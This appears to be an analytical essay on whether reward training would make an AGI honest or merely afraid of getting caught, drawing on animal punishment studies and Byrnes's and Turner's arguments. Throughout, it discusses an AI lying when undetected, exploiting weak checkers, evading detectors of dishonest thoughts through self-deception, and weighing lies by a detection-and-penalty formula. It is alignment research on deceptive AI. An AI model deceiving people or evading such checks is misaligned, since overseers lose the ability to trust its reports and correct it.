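An experiment that Solomon, Lucille Turner and Michael Lessac published in 1968 comes closer to Byrnes's question, because it tested dogs when they were alone. As with the puppies that refused horsemeat, the experimenters swatted dogs for going for a forbidden food, but this time they varied how soon the swat came. They later left each hungry dog alone with the food and recorded how long it held out. Dogs that had been swatted immediately held out much longer than dogs that had been swatted several seconds late.

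If the dog is swatted as it approaches the food or first touches it, the sight and smell of the food become the warning signals, and these are still present after the person leaves. If the swat comes after the dog has eaten, the most noticeable thing before it may be a person approaching with a newspaper, so the dog would have little to fear when alone. The signals that came just before the punishment could explain the dogs' behavior, even if they never reasoned about whether anyone would catch them.

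Solomon's 1964 review reports that delay weakened punishment in several kinds of apparatus. Making the punishment harsher may not predictably compensate for the delay. Perrin Cohen (1968), in *Punishment: the interactive effects of delay and intensity of shock*, shocked rats between 0 and 28 seconds after a response that earned a reward. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the shock in some rats, but in others it was small up to a certain strength and then large. Filling the delay with a signal seems to work better. In another experiment, rats shocked 24 seconds after pressing their preferred lever moved away from it less than rats shocked at once, but the difference disappeared when a signal filled the 24 seconds.

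People often discover lies days or weeks later. A brain-like AGI could presumably understand that a penalty on Friday was for a lie on Monday, so the delay might matter less to it than to a dog. But it would also understand how the developers had found out, which is what it needs to know to hide its lies better. A penalty while the AGI was composing the lie would avoid some of this problem, but something would have to recognize the lie before it had any visible effect.

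### Aversions that form early

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that an agent automatically wants reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, and that this process shapes what the agent wants. A strategy that the agent never tries is therefore never strengthened, however much reward it would have earned.

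On this view, an AGI might acquire its aversion to lying while its lies were still clumsy and usually failed. By the time it could distinguish safe lies from risky ones, it would already dislike both. In the example, lies about its reasoning would stay at −1 because the AGI would never tell the four lies needed to make them attractive. The dogs that kept jumping show that an aversion can outlast its cause. An AGI that understood its own learning might also deliberately avoid lying to keep its values.

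Byrnes accepts that an agent can protect its desires like this but doubts that it would happen here. An AGI can easily avoid something as distinct as forcing people to approve of it, but lying has no such clear boundary. It ranges, in many small steps, from not mentioning something that was barely worth mentioning to actively covering its tracks. In a dialogue with himself that he wrote before the 2025 essay, he describes an agent that earns a reward for stating what it believes. Sooner or later it earns the same reward for stating something it is only 95% sure of, and later for something it is 90% sure of, so it can start lying without ever deciding to.

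After a reader's comment, Byrnes de-emphasized the image of a smooth slope in the essay and noted that it doesn't settle the question. He still relies on the claims that the AGI must break rules to learn them and that some violations will go unnoticed. How much this matters depends on how often the AGI lapses. If it lied by accident once in a thousand opportunities, and half of those opportunities were hard to check, it would need about 8,000 opportunities to tell the four hard-to-check lies. With many users, it could have that many in a day. An early aversion would therefore last only if the AGI almost never lapsed or the aversion stopped changing with experience. Turner's point explains how an aversion to lying itself could form, but gives little reason to expect it to last.

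### Simple rules and better checkers

"Don't lie" is a simpler rule than "don't lie unless nobody will notice", and learning algorithms often favour simple rules. Byrnes replies that existing algorithms already learn exceptions when the exceptions help to predict reward. A program that plays Pac-Man can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. A preference for simplicity might lead the AGI to learn the simpler rule if it had no evidence either way, but it will have seen that breaking rules is sometimes rewarded.

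The comparison somewhat understates how hard it is for the AGI to predict whether someone will notice a lie. A ghost's colour is on the screen, whereas the AGI has to infer the chance of detection from what it knows about people. This would slow it down at first, but it would later need a good understanding of what people know and check for many honest purposes, such as teaching them, and could then use that understanding to predict which lies they would notice.

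Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that the reward function could become more intelligent along with the agent. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano had in mind, but takes him to mean that AI assistants would help people catch sneaky behaviour. He concedes that this could keep an AGI from going very far towards scheming, but objects that the assistants would still miss something, so the AGI would still want to avoid getting caught. He adds that the assistants would have the same problem if developers had trained them the same way.

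The worked example supports Christiano's position more than this suggests. If checkers caught at least 15% of the lies in every situation, no lie would be worth more than 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and telling the situations apart wouldn't help the AGI. But the AGI can look for situations where checkers catch fewer lies, or create them by explaining things in a way that checkers find hard to follow. And Byrnes is asking what the AGI would do if it knew for certain that nobody would catch it. Checking can make that situation rare, but it doesn't change what the AGI would do in it.

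In his dialogue, Byrnes also considers hiding the source of the penalty. People usually see a frown before they suffer any consequences, so they come to fear the frown. Suppose instead that developers paused the AGI each time it sent an email, scored the email, and delivered the score so that it seemed to result from sending the email. The AGI would never see anyone catch it, so it might not think about getting caught. Byrnes concludes that this is the best case for a behaviorist reward, but still a bad one, because the AGI would come to dislike the kind of cheating that can be detected and would behave much as if it feared detection.

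Penalties from a detector have sometimes taught language models to evade it and sometimes to be honest, so experience with these models doesn't settle the matter. Byrnes expects his argument to apply to them only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

### Getting caught thinking

A reward function that penalized the AGI's internal states could in principle distinguish an unnoticed lie from an honest answer, because the thoughts behind them differ even if the words don't. But a commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the same argument seems to apply, since if the detector of dishonest thoughts makes mistakes, the AGI could learn to lie in ways that don't trigger it. Byrnes partly agreed, and says in the essay that its main weakness is that it doesn't explain exactly how the argument fails for rewards that depend on internal states. He thinks it does fail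 for some of them, since most people have something like these rewards and don't scheme all the time. But it applies to at least some others, such as a reward for curiosity, which he thinks makes an AGI harder to align.

Human self-deception suggests one way an AGI could evade such a detector. Under the definition of deception given earlier, a house seller who recommends her roof deceives the buyer only if she thinks it is probably unsound. If she throws away the surveyor's letter unread and dwells on the dry winter, she may come to believe that the roof is fine and recommend it with a clear conscience. An AGI penalized for knowingly making false statements would have a similar incentive to believe whatever was convenient to say. False beliefs lead to bad plans, so this incentive would be strongest on subjects where being wrong did the AGI little harm.

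Penalizing dishonest thoughts still has an advantage over a behaviorist reward function, which cannot distinguish an unnoticed lie from an honest answer, however much its judgement improves. A detector of dishonest thoughts has access to the thoughts that differ between the two, and its makers can improve it. It is not known whether the detector would keep up with an AGI whose ways of thinking were changing.

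### Shame and pride

Byrnes hopes to learn from human drives how to make an AGI honest, so he has to ask whether human honesty is also a fear of getting caught. He says he is unusually scrupulous about not lying, and that when tempted, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. In his 2026 notes on alignment, he argues with himself about what this implies.

His pessimistic side argues that the image of getting caught comes to mind because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A much more capable agent could come up with lies whose discovery was hardly conceivable, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, shame makes people of roughly equal power cooperate because any of them might expose another, but it would not restrain an AGI far more powerful than everyone else. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power often behave badly.

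Byrnes's optimistic side notes that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by openly disagreeing with someone, although he knows it will annoy them and make them think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the disagreement would bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears falling short of this, especially in public but also in private. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years.

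Both sides can explain why people feel shame when alone, because Approval Reward comes to work with imagined onlookers too. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes it as strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but the optimist points out that it can even attach to someone who doesn't exist. A person who wants a cartoon hero to think well of her can't deceive or brainwash him, so she can only behave in ways he would admire.

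According to Byrnes, an AGI that was indifferent to people but very afraid of getting caught would be cautious but not nice, and it would wait until it had an excellent plan. He believes that people can have a pride in honesty that persists despite great differences in power, but that it develops only under certain conditions.

His evidence is mostly introspection, and people are not very reliable judges of their own motives. The die-rolling experiments are better evidence that people care about more than getting caught, although only a few dollars were at stake.

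The earlier calculation shows what pride would have to do. The fear of getting caught contributes the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so it shrinks to nothing as detection becomes impossible. Pride contributes a fixed amount, *c*, whenever the AGI knows that it is lying:

Value of a lie = gain − (chance of detection × penalty) − *c*

To deter a lie about the AGI's reasoning with a gain of 1, a 2% chance of detection and a penalty of 10, *c* has to be more than 0.8. If detection is impossible, *c* has to be more than the gain itself, which is 1 here but could be 1,000 for another lie. An AGI with great power over people would probably have opportunities for undetectable lies with large gains, and the experiments with dice are little evidence of whether human pride would be strong enough to prevent them. *c* also has to come from something other than outside checks. If the AGI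 had learned it only from penalties for lies that people noticed, each unnoticed lie would reduce it.
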